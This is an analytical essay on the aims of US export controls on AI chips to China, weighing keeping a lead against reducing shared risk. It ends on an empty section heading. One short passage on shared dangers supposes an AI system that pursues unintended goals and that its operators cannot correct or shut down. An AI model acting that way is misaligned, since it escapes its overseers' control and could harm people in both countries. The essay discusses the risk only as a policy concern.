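# Keeping a Lead or Reducing Shared Risk: The Aims of US Policy on AI Chips for China

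## What do "relative advantage" and "mutual risk reduction" mean for AI chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before sending its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Washington had already restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, such as the telecoms company Huawei, but the 2022 rules covered the whole country, and also the machines that make advanced chips. Successive administrations have since tightened and loosened the rules many times, and in November 2026 the second Trump administration extended them to Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

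A government might restrict chips for two different reasons. One is relative advantage, which means being ahead of a rival and is measured by the gap between the two sides, regardless of how much either has. The US government adopted this as its stated goal in a September 2022 speech that called for as large a lead as possible. The other is mutual risk reduction, which means lowering the chance of a disaster that would harm both sides, or the damage it would do, if necessary by limiting both. This has traditionally been the aim of arms control.

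### AI chips and compute

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon with up to billions of components that store, move or process data. Logic chips do the processing. AI chips are logic chips optimised for one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which they perform many trillions of times a second. An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters using examples, and they run it by applying the finished parameters to a user's request. Training and running a model both consist mostly of that same operation. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units, a type of chip originally designed to render video.

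"Compute" usually means the processing power that AI chips supply. Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, need a great deal of it. Large-scale training and use often take thousands of specialised chips in a single data centre with a heavy power supply, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers also need data and good algorithms, but the same paper notes that these, along with finished models, are much harder for governments to withhold. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can refuse to ship them, an inspector can find a building full of them, and anyone can count them.

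Few firms can make AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei among the designers, but most of these companies have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows only one supplier of them, the Dutch company ASML.

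American firms are strongest at the beginning of the chip supply chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023) put their share of 2021 revenue at 64% for logic chips, 72% for chip-design software and licensing, and 42% for manufacturing equipment. Those figures are now old, but they explain why Washington has so much influence over factories in Asia. China has its own chip designers and a large foundry, SMIC, which in early 2023 was a generation or two behind the leading factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

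### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, in which advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. For AI chips, the most important destinations are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS saw a risk that chips would pass through them to other buyers.

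Officials can approve exports that require a licence, so much depends on how they treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from a refusal, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 sold to buyers in China, on several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must screen its own customers, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

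Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign firms and organisations that the government regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy, and a seller needs a licence to supply them even with many ordinary goods. The list covers only the firms named on it, which is a weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in 2020, and the new company could resume buying from American suppliers because BIS never listed it. For AI chips, BIS also looks at ownership. In May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*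 (2026).

US rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule lets BIS require a licence for an item made abroad if its maker used US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied this to any firm making chips for Huawei with American tools, which had a very wide effect because nearly every advanced factory uses some. Allied governments have partly joined in. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align their own controls on chipmaking machines, and when BIS widened the rule in December 2024 it offered exemptions to countries that had done so, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

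Until recently this system had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent remote access to one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November 2026 rule reverses that position for large amounts of AI compute.

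### Total processing performance

All of these rules need a way to say how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise and take more work to multiply. A chip that does 300 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that does 150 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles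 several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into it if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the 4,800 threshold by wiring together many small, efficient chips.

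BIS introduced these measures in 2023 because its first thresholds had proved easy to avoid. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia made the H800 for China, a version of its H100 chip with a slower connection between chips, which put it below the limit. When BIS restricted the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory. TPP measures arithmetic performance but does not measure memory speed, which matters a good deal when a trained model answers requests. The January 2026 rule therefore limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

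The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to whole data centres. Sellers need a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

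### The two aims in one example

Suppose side A has 10 units of compute and side B has 2. A could deny B chips, leaving B with 1 unit. Or the two could agree that neither will hold more than 5 units, which would halve A's compute and leave B's at 2 units.

| | A | B | Gap (A − B) | Ratio (A ÷ B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Denial | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Mutual cap of 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |

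Someone in A's government who wants relative advantage will call denial a success and the cap a failure, because A's lead, measured as a ratio or a gap, grows under denial and shrinks under the cap. This person does not care about the absolute amounts. If both sides doubled their compute, to 20 and 4, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would double, so by this standard A would have lost nothing.

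For someone who wants mutual risk reduction, the cap succeeds if it makes a catastrophe less likely, or less bad, for A and B together. The table has no column for danger, so it cannot show whether this has happened. The answer depends on which catastrophe one has in mind and on how compute contributes to it.

### The dangers both sides share

A danger is shared if it would hurt both countries no matter which one caused it. Four such dangers come up often in arguments over AI and China.

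Third parties, such as terrorist groups or criminal gangs, could misuse AI. They might steal a capable model, or download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters), and use it to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said large AI models could make it possible to improve the design of weapons of mass destruction. Anyone with such a model, whether a government or a small group, could get this help.

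People could lose control of an AI system, meaning that it pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. If the system were capable enough, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it.

Military AI could cause accidents. A targeting system might mistake an airliner for a bomber, or a warning system might report an attack that is not happening. BIS lists faster military decisions among the benefits AI could bring an adversary. But faster decisions also leave officers less time to notice the system's mistakes, which also endangers the people they might attack in error.

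Fear could also start a war without any malfunction. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage through AI may sabotage the rival's data centres, strike first in some other way, or rush its own systems into service before testing them.

### When the aims agree

The two policies in the example affect these dangers differently. If every unit of compute in the world adds equally to the risk of loss of control, no matter who owns it, denial lowers that risk from 12 to 11 and the cap lowers it to 7.

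But B's developers might be much less careful than A's. Suppose each of B's units carries *w* times the danger of one of A's. The total danger is then 10 + 2*w* at the start, 10 + *w* under denial and 5 + 2*w* under the cap, so denial is safer than the cap whenever *w* is greater than 5. With *w* at 10, the totals are 30, 20 and 25. A person who cares only about shared risk should then want A to deny B chips, so both aims favor denial.

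If the danger is that B will start a war because it fears falling behind, relative advantage and mutual risk reduction call for opposite policies. Denial doubles the ratio between the two sides, while the cap halves it.

The example also leaves out changes over time, which could undermine either policy. A cap of 5 still lets B grow. If B reaches the cap, A loses its lead, and with *w* at 10 the total danger rises to 55, far above where it began. Denial works only while B cannot replace the missing chips with its own. The Congressional Research Service reports that some participants in the American debate argue the controls encourage China to develop its own chips, but adds that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance.

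Some measures serve both aims on almost any assumptions. One is keeping advanced chips away from terrorists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes the whole series of rules since 2022 as directed at "malicious state and non-state actors" in the PRC and elsewhere. Another is tracking where the chips are, which a government needs to know to stop smuggling and inspectors would need to know to check a mutual cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI if they could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips were doing something else.

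That argument depends on the supply chain staying as narrow as it is now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, and that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires. Either change would make denial less effective and a mutual cap harder to check. A denial policy that sped up the growth of China's chip industry could therefore shrink the US lead and weaken both countries' ability to limit the danger.

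## What has the US government said its chip controls are for?

US officials have given five main reasons for their decisions about which AI chips China may buy: to keep the largest possible lead, to deny China's military useful technology, to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, to earn money from the sales, and to make AI safer. These reasons can conflict, since keeping the largest possible lead means refusing some sales that would keep Chinese companies dependent. Only safety could count as reducing shared risk, and officials have rarely given it as a reason for the chip controls, even in years when they were talking to Beijing about AI risk.

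### The end of the sliding scale

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first countrywide chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech at a summit on emerging technologies. According to the White House transcript, he said the United States had long tried to keep "relative" advantages over its competitors in key technologies, using a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan thought the world had become too dangerous for that. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

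Under a sliding scale, the chips China may buy improve as American chips do. Suppose the policy is to stay two generations ahead and the best American chip is generation 10, so China may buy generation 8. When American firms reach generation 12, China may buy generation 10. The 2022 aim doesn't specify how large the lead should be, so an official who follows it can never say that the lead is now big enough to let China buy a better chip.

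Sullivan used the word "relative" only for the older, more modest policy. Both policies aim for relative advantage in the sense defined in the previous section, and they differ only in the size of the gap they aim for. Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), described the new aim as extending "absolute advantage", in a conversation published as Brookings' *US-China Relations Through the Lens of Technology Competition* (2022). He was contrasting it with staying a couple of generations ahead, not saying that the United States needed a fixed amount of compute.

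Chhabra also said it made no sense to restrict something a rival could copy overnight. He said the same of products that a firm in another country would sell instead, because the control would fail and the American company would lose its market. Chipmaking machines were his clearest case of a technology worth controlling, because copying them takes a lot of time and money.

Sullivan gave a second reason for the controls in his speech. Earlier that year the United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sullivan said that Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent transfers but also impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their armies' abilities on the battlefield. The speech presented AI as a source of scientific discoveries, economic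 growth and military power, and did not mention accidents or any other danger that the United States and China might share.

In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, the trade specialist William Reinsch called the passage on export controls the most explicit statement yet of a policy shift. He objected that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and which the government was counting on for future innovations. He also thought the shift abandoned a long-standing preference for strict controls on a small number of items.

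### Military uses and the "small yard"

BIS gave narrower reasons for the rules themselves. When it announced the October 2022 controls, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. When it tightened the rules a year later, it said the aim was to close loopholes and restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

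These reasons all concern harm the Chinese state might do with the chips. Someone who cared only about those uses could sell chips to a Chinese hospital, provided the hospital did not pass them on. That sale would still conflict with the aim of keeping a lead, because the hospital's chips would add to China's stock of compute.

Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning that Washington would strictly control a few technologies. This can be consistent with seeking the largest possible lead, because the number of technologies under control is separate from how far ahead the United States wants to be in each of them. But AI chips make this distinction hard to maintain. Although they are a single product, companies in almost any industry may want them, so controlling them affects much more of the Chinese economy than controlling, say, missile engines.

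By January 2024 Sullivan was describing the controls more mildly. At an event the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he said they focused on chipmaking tools, supercomputing and the most advanced chips, which were critical to military modernisation. He said the controls were "not about holding anybody back". American officials had told their Chinese counterparts that the measures were not meant to undermine China's prosperity.

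Stephen Hadley, who had held Sullivan's job under George W. Bush, asked whether Washington should admit to Beijing that some of these measures would harm the Chinese economy anyway. Sullivan did not deny the harm. He replied that he had been telling Chinese officials in advance what the United States would do and why, and that China had long taken security measures that hurt American workers and companies.

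"Not about holding anybody back" is hard to reconcile with "as large of a lead as possible". A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, and refusing to sell chips mainly slows the rival. Sullivan probably meant that the United States was not trying to hold back China's economy as a whole, though he was willing to hold back its most advanced computing. He did not want to seek an advantage over China everywhere. At the same event, he said that in Africa the United States should not ask how to gain relative advantage over China in each country, because doing so would warp its policy.

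### Leadership and talks in the same speech

In October 2024 Sullivan launched a presidential memorandum on AI and national security in a speech at the National Defense University. The memorandum had three parts: securing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and building international partnerships. He discussed chips in the part on leadership, alongside visas for foreign scientists and electricity for data centres. He said the government had limited its competitors' access to the most advanced chips needed to train and use frontier AI systems "with national security implications", and to the tools for making those chips.

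Sullivan returned to China when he discussed international partnerships. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in late 2023 to hold talks on AI risk, and experts from the two governments had met in Geneva in May 2024. He said the United States should always be willing to talk in order to understand the risks better and correct misperceptions. He did not connect the chip limits to the talks, either as a concession that might be traded for progress or as another way to make AI safer.

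He did discuss the safety of American systems at length, but as a way to stay ahead. He argued that officials and soldiers who doubt a system is reliable will be slow to use it, so testing and standards would let the United States adopt AI faster. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards had allowed trains to run at higher speeds. The argument may well be right, but although it gives the United States a reason to make its own AI reliable, it would not give it a reason to limit itself when caution and speed conflict.

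The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, had the stated purpose closest to safety of any of the chip rules. It set terms for exporting advanced chips and models around the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving access to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. Under this rule, access depended on a buyer's conduct as well as its nationality. The Trump administration formally rescinded it with a rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale.

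### The AI Action Plan and Sullivan's later account

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. About a week later Sullivan, by then a professor at Harvard, discussed it with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Sullivan said the plan called for staying ahead of China and denying it high-end compute, and he thought much of the plan reflected a bipartisan consensus. He also praised its proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which is unrelated to chip exports but would reduce a risk to every country by making it harder to build a dangerous pathogen.

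Sullivan's main complaint was that the administration was not following its own plan. It had just decided to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. He called this a "dissonance" between the plan and the policy.

In the same interview he gave his fullest public account of why the controls exist. The original idea, he said, was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could turn into a national security advantage and use against the United States. He wanted American developers to reach very powerful AI first, and he thought denying China high-end compute would help. A lead at the frontier would bring military and intelligence capabilities and tools of economic coercion.

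Labenz objected that the justification kept changing. He said supporters of the controls had first talked about military applications, then about preventing China from building frontier models, and now some hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He suggested that this last goal meant denying ordinary Chinese people the benefits of AI. Sullivan conceded that generative AI had changed his view of which technologies should be restricted, but said the aim was still a national security advantage. He did not believe the controls would stop Chinese people from having AI doctors.

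Sullivan argued that the United States could not limit chip sales to civilian uses because of civil-military fusion, the Chinese doctrine under which technology companies work closely with the armed forces. He saw no meaningful way to enforce a condition that a chip be used for one purpose and not another. If he is right, a government that wants to deny chips only to the Chinese military must deny them to all of China, so the narrow military aim and the broad aim of keeping a lead produce the same rule. The Trump administration's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips relies on the opposite assumption, since the conditions published in the Federal Register include limits on military end uses.

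Labenz also asked whether Beijing might see the controls as Tokyo saw the American oil embargo in 1941. Sullivan was sceptical, saying that withholding the most advanced chips was far from a full embargo, that Chinese leaders seemed to believe they could make their own, and that he had seen no sign they had decided to go to war over the issue. He was answering the charge that the controls increase a shared danger, not claiming that they reduce one. Sullivan did care about AI risk, and he mentioned the dialogue he had helped to start with Beijing, but he treated the risk as a matter for diplomacy alongside the competition.

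### Selling chips to keep China dependent

While Sullivan was defending denial, support was growing in Washington for selling China chips a step or two below the best. Supporters argued that Chinese developers would get chips from somewhere. If they could buy American ones, Chinese chip designers would have fewer customers and less money to improve their products, and developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware. In their view, these sales would keep the United States ahead and China reliant on it.

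*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, largely persuaded President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this. Huang had a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that does not make it false. Lutnick made this argument on CNBC in July 2025, saying that Washington wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology.

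The policy that followed resembles the sliding scale Sullivan had rejected. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved buyers in China. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips there.

The cases for dependence and denial both depend on how quickly China can make its own chips, a question Chhabra raised in 2022. If it will take a long time, denial works and there is little need to sell. If China can do it soon, denial achieves little, but dependence will not last long either. The case for selling is strongest in between, when China could build its own industry but would do so more slowly if Chinese companies had to compete with Nvidia for customers. Even then, the leverage the United States gains from being able to cut China off is awkward to use, because every cut-off gives Chinese companies another reason to switch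 to domestic chips.

Sales so far offer little support for the dependence argument. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. But Nvidia said it made only limited shipments and had since stopped them, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity" of Chinese orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips, as Mint reported. China would presumably have bought more if it were becoming dependent. Still, this is a weak test. Licensing took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, so the result shows little about what would have happened if Nvidia had been free to sell as many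 chips as it liked from the start.

The approvals are also hard to reconcile with the military reason for the controls. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

### Taking a share of the sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. For the H200 the figure rose to 25%. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff, instead of a revenue share, when they enter the United States for the required laboratory testing. The Straits Times reported in *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that Democrats in Congress called the arrangement "an unconstitutional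 export tax".

Revenue gives the government a reason to permit sales and also to keep the controls, since without a licence requirement it would have nothing to charge for. But the government then earns more when China buys more, while an official trying to widen the lead should want China to buy less. A charge also doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military. It can support the dependence argument only if it is small enough not to drive buyers to Chinese alternatives.

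### Bessent against Lutnick

The disagreement inside the Trump administration became public in November 2026. It centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese firms had used its computing power remotely, and investigators were examining whether it had also diverted chips to China, which it denied. On 12 November Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. China has denied the spying allegations.

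*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department had failed to act each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China", and the others present replied that China was already doing what he feared. These details come from unnamed officials, most of them apparently on Bessent's side. A Commerce Department spokesperson disputed part of the account, telling Curi and Caputo that Bessent had never confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed as they reported.

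Bessent then said publicly, on 13 November, that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". He added that Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Since the policy allowed H200 sales, this description fits only if Bessent was thinking of arithmetic performance, on which the two chips are roughly equal, and ignoring the H200's better memory.

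Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. WilmerHale read the phrase as a sign of the split. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The agency also said it wanted the world to adopt American technology without letting others use it to threaten US security.

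Bessent won the argument over remote access, but he did not try to reverse the policy on direct sales. On 20 November he said the proper restrictions were now in place and he expected no change to Nvidia's exports to China. Asked about disagreement in the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

The two men therefore disagreed about enforcement rather than the purpose of chip controls. Lutnick had accepted the dependence argument but reportedly objected in November that enforcement would provoke Beijing. Bessent wanted to enforce existing restrictions. Trump described the choice to reporters in similar terms, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. He said one view was that "you don't want to insult China", and the other was to "do what you have to do". He would not say that either was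 wrong. Fear of escalation is a reason not to enforce a control, and it has had an effect. The Straits Times reported that Commerce had added no companies to its trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

### How the reasons fit together

The reasons conflict, for example, over whether to sell China a chip that is good but not the best.

| Reason | Who gave it | Sell China a second-tier chip? |
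|---|---|---|
| Lead | Sullivan and Chhabra in 2022, Sullivan in 2024, the AI Action Plan in 2025 | No, if it narrows the gap |
| Military denial | BIS in 2022 and 2023, Sullivan in 2022 and 2024 | No, if the military could use it |
| Dependence | Huang and Lutnick | Yes, if it weakens Chinese chipmakers |
| Revenue | The Trump administration, through its charges on sales | Yes, for a fee |
| Safety | BIS, in part, in January 2025 | Depends on who would use it and how carefully |

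Keeping a lead and denying chips to China's military have been stated aims under both presidents. Trump has, if anything, stated the first more bluntly than Sullivan did. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, "wins". Keeping China dependent on US chips and raising revenue became important aims only in his second term, and both are reasons to sell. Officials can pursue them while keeping a lead by selling only older chips, but then they have to decide how far behind China should be, a decision that Sullivan's 2022 formula was meant to make unnecessary.

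The US government has rarely given reducing shared risk as a reason for its chip controls. The two exceptions are rules from January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule set conditions on buyers, and in the due-diligence rule BIS named malicious non-state actors as well as states. But neither rule capped how much compute American developers could use, and BIS did not present either as a step towards limits on both sides.

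In November 2026 Bessent pushed through the remote access rule and then flew to Shenzhen, where he planned to talk to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, about AI safety protocols, standards for testing models and an emergency hotline. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the export controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought Bessent was signalling that working with Beijing on AI risk was a priority, but that he would not give up limits on chip exports for it.

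## Which of the two aims do the rules themselves serve?

Judged by their text, the chip rules mainly serve to keep the US lead. None of them limits how much compute American companies may use at home, and they give Chinese companies few ways to earn better access by handling AI responsibly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to reducing shared risk, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

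A rule can serve a different aim from the one officials gave for it. A rule that officials wrote to hold China back may still make a disaster less likely for both countries, and one that they present as a safety measure may only widen the US lead.

### Five questions about a rule

1. Does it limit the United States as well? A government that only wants to stay ahead has no reason to limit itself. A government that fears an accident in any laboratory, including its own, does.
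2. Is its threshold tied to a dangerous capability, or to the distance from the frontier? A threshold about danger should move when people learn more about what is dangerous. A threshold about the lead should move, or deliberately stay still, as American products improve.
3. Can China earn relief by some conduct, such as accepting inspections or testing its models? If access depends only on nationality, the rule gives a Chinese laboratory no reason to be careful.
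4. Does it produce information that both sides can use? A count of chips that only Washington sees helps Washington enforce the rule. Beijing would need to see some of it before it could trust a mutual limit.
5. Does it reach third parties who might misuse AI, such as terrorists or criminals? They threaten both countries.

The answer to one question isn't enough to tell which aim a rule serves. Keeping explosives from a terrorist group limits only one side but protects everyone else, so a rule can fail the first question and still reduce a shared danger. A rule that fails most of the questions is harder to explain as a way to reduce shared danger.

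### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

Besides controlling chips and chipmaking machines, the October 2022 rules restricted what American citizens could do to help China produce them. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* describes the rules as unusual because the United States acted alone, against one country, and over goods that were essentially commercial. It also reports that the Biden administration considered China's ability to make such goods for itself a threat to national security, regardless of what any particular factory was making.

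The threshold of 4,800 TPP was just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chipmakers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, as TPP does, so the A100's TPP is 312 times 16, or 4,992.

| Nvidia chip | Announced | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
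| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

BIS has kept the 4,800 figure ever since. The best chip a Chinese company can buy without a licence is therefore about as powerful as it was then, while American chips have become several times more powerful. Under the old sliding scale, BIS would have raised the number with each new generation. Keeping it fixed lets the gap grow without a new rule.

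A fixed threshold could also be a safety measure, since a dangerous amount of compute stays dangerous when Nvidia launches a better product, but this threshold applies to each chip and does not limit how many a buyer may own. A laboratory could gather a very large amount of compute from chips just below the line, though it would pay more for chips, electricity and networking. The rule made frontier AI slower and more expensive to develop in China, but it did not define any total amount of compute as too dangerous.

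The October 2023 rule dropped a test based on the speed of connections between chips and added one based on performance density. It also created a milder category, 3A090.b, for chips somewhat below the main threshold. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), this category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, narrowly missed both tests.

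BIS had anticipated some of this. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that sellers had to report to BIS before shipping, and says the rule in effect extended licensing to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. Some of those countries were hostile states, but BIS chose countries based on the risk of diversion. The rule did not cover a criminal group renting chips in an allied country.

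The argument that these thresholds are meant to reduce risk rests on the military purpose in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). If better AI in Chinese weapons would make war more likely, or if Chinese developers were much less careful than American ones, slowing them would protect both countries. These claims about China might stop being true, but the rules include no way for BIS to relax the threshold if Chinese developers became more careful.

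In December 2024 BIS went further up the supply chain, adding more than 140 entries to the Entity List and extending US jurisdiction over chipmaking machines built abroad, even those with very little American content. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* quotes the agency's aim of limiting China's ability to "indigenize" advanced production. That aim looks like denial for its own sake, but the controls could also help verify a mutual limit, because inspectors could count chips more easily if few factories could make them. They would still need Beijing's consent to inspect anything in China.

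### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule extended licensing requirements for the most powerful chips to the whole world, then eased them for buyers based on their location and commitments. Eighteen countries formed a favoured tier. Others received national allocations, and trusted companies could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them build data centres if they met conditions on access and security. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two versions of this status, one covering many countries and one covering a single country.

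It also controlled models for the first time. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the licence requirement covered the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of closed models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of total training compute, which is a better guide to what a system can do than the power of any one chip.

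Even so, the threshold partly followed the frontier, because BIS did not control published weights and exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally powerful one. But if a developer had published a dangerous model, the rule would have relaxed its control over closed models with the same abilities.

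The rule did little to limit the United States. It restricted where American companies with the multi-country status could place their computing power, but not how much of it they could have. Companies in countries such as Poland or India could gain access by accepting security conditions, but Chinese companies could not, because the older controls on China stayed in place.

The security conditions are the strongest evidence that the rule reduced shared risk. A data centre that protects model weights makes them harder to steal, whether the thief works for Beijing or a terrorist group. China would also benefit from this protection.

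But the country allocations also fit a policy of staying ahead. They would have slowed the growth of computing power in many countries that were not American adversaries, while the United States and its closest allies could build as much as they liked. If the only aim had been to keep models safe, BIS could have required the same security everywhere without national limits. The limits make more sense if Washington wanted the United States and its allies to control most frontier AI. Officials might reply that they could not verify security in so many places at once, which would be a safety reason for limiting growth.

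BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. At the same time, it issued guidance warning that renting out chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that BIS might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses. This guidance ties the restriction to a danger more directly than a chip threshold does, but it uses the customer's nationality to identify that danger.

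### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

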